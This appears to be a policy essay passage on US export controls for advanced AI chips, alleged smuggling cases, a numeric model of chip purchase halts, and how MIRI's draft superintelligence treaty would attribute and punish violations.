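Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide large amounts of computing to a company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, at one data centre or several linked ones. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the control can also apply to chips already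 installed abroad if the data centre later starts serving such customers. If a data centre will not disclose its customers, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before exporting.

One Nvidia H100 chip counts for 15,824 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations but about 39 days to perform 10^24. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, proposes a limit of 10^24. A Chinese company could therefore break that limit using rented chips that need no American licence.

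The chip export rule is a partial embargo that applies by nationality. It covers a Chinese company that has never broken an agreement but would not cover a French company that had. Exporters must identify who owns a customer, but nobody has to show that the customer did anything wrong. The controls are therefore easy to impose but do little to deter violations, because a company cannot escape them by complying. Baker and colleagues suggest that checking how exported chips are used could replace bans on whole countries, which also block harmless uses. Access to chips could then become a reward for compliance.

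The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are too likely to pass them on. It exempts companies with American headquarters, subject to reporting by the exporter (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). Chips going to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except for preapproved parties, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS presumably cannot tell in advance which buyers are dishonest, so it restricts nearly all of them.

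The Commerce Department will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This resembles a due diligence duty, except that the United States alone defines the duty, judges whether others have met it and sets the penalty.

### Who took the blame for diverted chips

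On 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million of servers with Nvidia chips to China in 2023 and 2024. They say he gave manufacturers false documents naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where exports needed no licence at the time, and then had freight companies send the servers on to China. No court has yet tested the allegations.

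The Los Angeles Times describes the evidence in the indictment. Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipment companies in Malaysia. A purchase order shows 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, and a packing list shows them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 servers had gone to China.

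This evidence consists of payments, paperwork and messages, which identify people better than chip logs or power meters do. The email would also matter under a reporting rule, because it told an official of Malaysia, the transit country, about the diversion. Malaysia would then have had to pass the information on or explain why it had not.

Prosecutors charged Lui with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. They also allege that the Chinese government was among the buyers, but they did not accuse China of a breach. China has no duty to obey American export law. If an agreement had banned unregistered purchases, a ministry that bought the servers would have put China in breach, without any need to prove that China controlled anyone else involved. The evidence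 described in the press shows that the servers went to China but does not link them to a particular ministry.

The case moved slowly by the standards of an AI agreement. If every server held eight chips, the usual number, $300 million at the price in that purchase order would have bought about 8,500 chips. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed for two years, those chips could have performed about 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the limit in the hypothetical agreement.

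A second case concerns Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, a news repost and so a weaker source, reports that Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies in February 2025. They examined whether Megaspeed and an individual had made false declarations when buying servers. American officials inspected the company that June, and Singapore barred the individual from returning. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so the possible offence was making false declarations under Singaporean law.

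Sales records can also point to the wrong country. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. An inspectorate that built its chip register from invoices would look in Singapore for hundreds of thousands of chips that are elsewhere.

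Prosecutors have blamed individuals in other cases too. In March 2026 the United States charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting billions of dollars' worth of chips, and he pleaded not guilty (NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*). In September Taiwan indicted nine people. Yet the November rule restricted buyers across whole countries, including Singapore, which had been investigating its own companies and cooperating with American checks. Criminal courts can punish individuals, but only after the chips have been diverted.

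### A halt on new chips, in numbers

Suppose that state A has 4 million chips and state B has 1 million, and that each would add 1 million a year. After two years, the possible measures would give these results:

| Measure | A's chips | B's chips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 6 million | 3 million | 2:1 |
| Halt on both | 4 million | 1 million | 4:1 |
| Halt on both, with 200,000 a year leaking to B | 4 million | 1.4 million | 2.9:1 |
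| Halt on B only | 6 million | 1 million | 6:1 |
| Halt on A only | 4 million | 3 million | 1.3:1 |

Halting both states' purchases treats them identically but favours A, because B was catching up in relative terms and the halt preserves A's lead. B would probably call this an embargo against itself, and A would point out that both had given up 2 million chips. Targeting the wrong state would shift the balance more. If A broke the agreement and the council halted only B's purchases, A's advantage would grow from 4:1 to 6:1.

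A leak of 200,000 chips a year would be large compared with known cases, equal to about 23 operations a year of the size alleged against Lui. But leaks matter more as chips wear out. Suppose a fifth of each state's chips fail each year. The leak would then exactly replace B's losses while A's stock shrank, and after five years A would have 1.3 million chips to B's 1 million. Without any halt, the ratio would be almost the same, at 4.7 million to 3.7 million. The leaky halt would therefore barely change A's relative lead, but the two states together would have 2.3 million chips instead of 8.4 million. That might satisfy a government that wanted the halt for safety, but it would not satisfy one that wanted to stay ahead.

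Export controls alone could not enforce such a halt, because China has its own emerging chip industry. The MIRI draft would require monitoring of chip factories and stop production at any plant that inspectors could not track. It would also let the governing council cap total annual production. Its commentary discusses a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if smuggling proved impossible to prevent, though this would also mean losing the chips' harmless uses. Scher and Thiergart also say that tracking chips depends on preventing smuggling. They note that export controls can make verification easier by keeping chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to cooperate.

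Chip counts also don't reflect improvements in software. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If B's methods improved threefold a year during a complete halt and A's only twofold, A's effective advantage would fall from 4:1 to 1.8:1 in two years. Partly for this reason, the draft would restrict research as well as chips.

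### What draft treaties would do to a violator

The MIRI draft has three different ways of restricting chips, and they need very different amounts of attribution.

The draft's embargo applies to states that have not joined. Members could buy chips from one another with a presumption of approval, while non-members would face a presumption of denial. Applying the embargo requires no finding of a violation, because it is public knowledge which states have signed. The embargo gives states a reason to join, but it treats a member that cheats in secret the same as one that complies.

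Other restrictions depend on the site. The draft's technical body could order a pause if monitoring of a training run showed worrying abilities. If inspectors could not verify what a cluster was doing, its chips would have to stay off until they could. An operator that obstructed monitoring would therefore lose the use of its chips, even without proof of a forbidden run.

A member that suspected another of a violation could demand an explanation, which the accused would have to give within five days. If the governing council then found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI facilities.

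The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would act only by consensus, so it could not make a finding against either without that state's agreement. Each could also veto decisions of the technical body, including an order to pause a run on its own territory. The procedure could work against a smaller state that both wanted to restrain, but it would fail in a dispute between the two states that matter most.

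The draft compensates for this by letting members act alone. Any member with "credible evidence" that a state or other actor was building superintelligence, or was about to, could take Protective Actions that were necessary and proportionate. It would normally have to try measures such as trade restrictions first, but not in an emergency. It would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

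So the harshest measure would need the least procedure. The draft does not define credible evidence, and the government taking action would judge its own evidence. The council would review the action afterwards, but again by consensus, so the United States or China could block criticism of its own strike. The draft also presumes that unauthorised AI development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove intent.

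MIRI's researchers argue that stating these powers openly makes deterrence clearer, and that written limits could reduce abuse. They also make the fair point that states would act alone against a threat of this size whatever the treaty said. But a treaty that licensed force on one government's assessment would make attribution errors much more dangerous. Grading the evidence separately for the site, the organisation and the state would also help, since a strike on another country should need independent confirmation of who was responsible.

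The MIRI draft's commentary also suggests "killswitches" that would let American and Chinese officials shut down each other's clusters. Baker and colleagues would rather require several parties to approve enforcement through verification devices, to prevent abuse. This protects innocent states from false accusations, but it can also let a guilty state block enforcement. One compromise would be to let a single party order a pause of a few days and require wider approval to extend it.

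An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. It draws on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which handle violators more gradually. The Convention's Conference of the States Parties may suspend a member's rights, as it did with Syria, and recommend collective measures in serious cases. Neither treaty authorises a member to attack another on its own evidence. An AI agreement modelled on them would be safer for a wrongly accused state but far too slow to stop a training run. Syria's rights stayed suspended for more than five years, and Assad's government never complied.

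### How far the evidence from civil wars carries over

The statistical findings on how long embargoed wars last do not carry over to AI competition. A hazard model needs an event that ends each case, and civil war researchers can use a military victory or a settlement. AI competition has no battle deaths to show whether it is continuing, and it could end when one state gains a lead that nobody can close, when the rivals sign an agreement, or when systems reach some level of ability. A halt on chips could delay one of these and hasten another. The competition between the United States and China is also a single case, so researchers have no large set of cases to compare it with.

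It is even unclear whether a longer halt would be good or bad. A longer war usually means more suffering, but the halt in the MIRI draft is meant to last for decades if necessary, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. Its supporters would consider a longer halt a success, but a state that was catching up when the halt began would not.

Hogendoorn's account of relative strength partly applies to AI chips. In his unequal case, the better-armed side's relative advantage grew because both armies lost the same number of guns. Chips wear out roughly in proportion to how many a state has, so a complete halt would preserve the leader's relative advantage but not increase it. The weaker side would still complain that a neutral rule had fixed it in an inferior position.

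Equal treatment does not always spare an innocent party. In the chip example, B ends up with 1 million chips whether the halt covers both states or only B. Covering A as well only lowers A's advantage from 6:1 to 4:1. That ratio may decide who survives a war, but hospitals and companies in B lose just as much computing either way. The case for restricting everyone is therefore stronger when the danger is military than when the main loss is economic.

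The evidence on how embargoes leak is probably the most useful. Arms embargoes often fail because weapons get through neighbouring countries, brokers and false papers, and the chip cases look similar. But the supply of advanced chips is much easier to control than that of rifles. According to the MIRI draft, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. AI chips are also closer to sophisticated weapons, which embargoes have stopped better than small arms.

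There is little reason to expect a halt to push rivals towards a settlement the way a stalemate in war sometimes does. A government that loses soldiers every month has a reason to negotiate, but one that has only stopped buying chips might be content to wait, especially if it was ahead.

The naval treaties between the world wars may be a better comparison, because they fixed ratios between rivals that were at peace. In 1922 Japan agreed to limit the tonnage of its largest warships to 60 per cent of the American or British limit. In 1934, after failing to win parity, it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Under the chip halt, B would have to accept 25 per cent.
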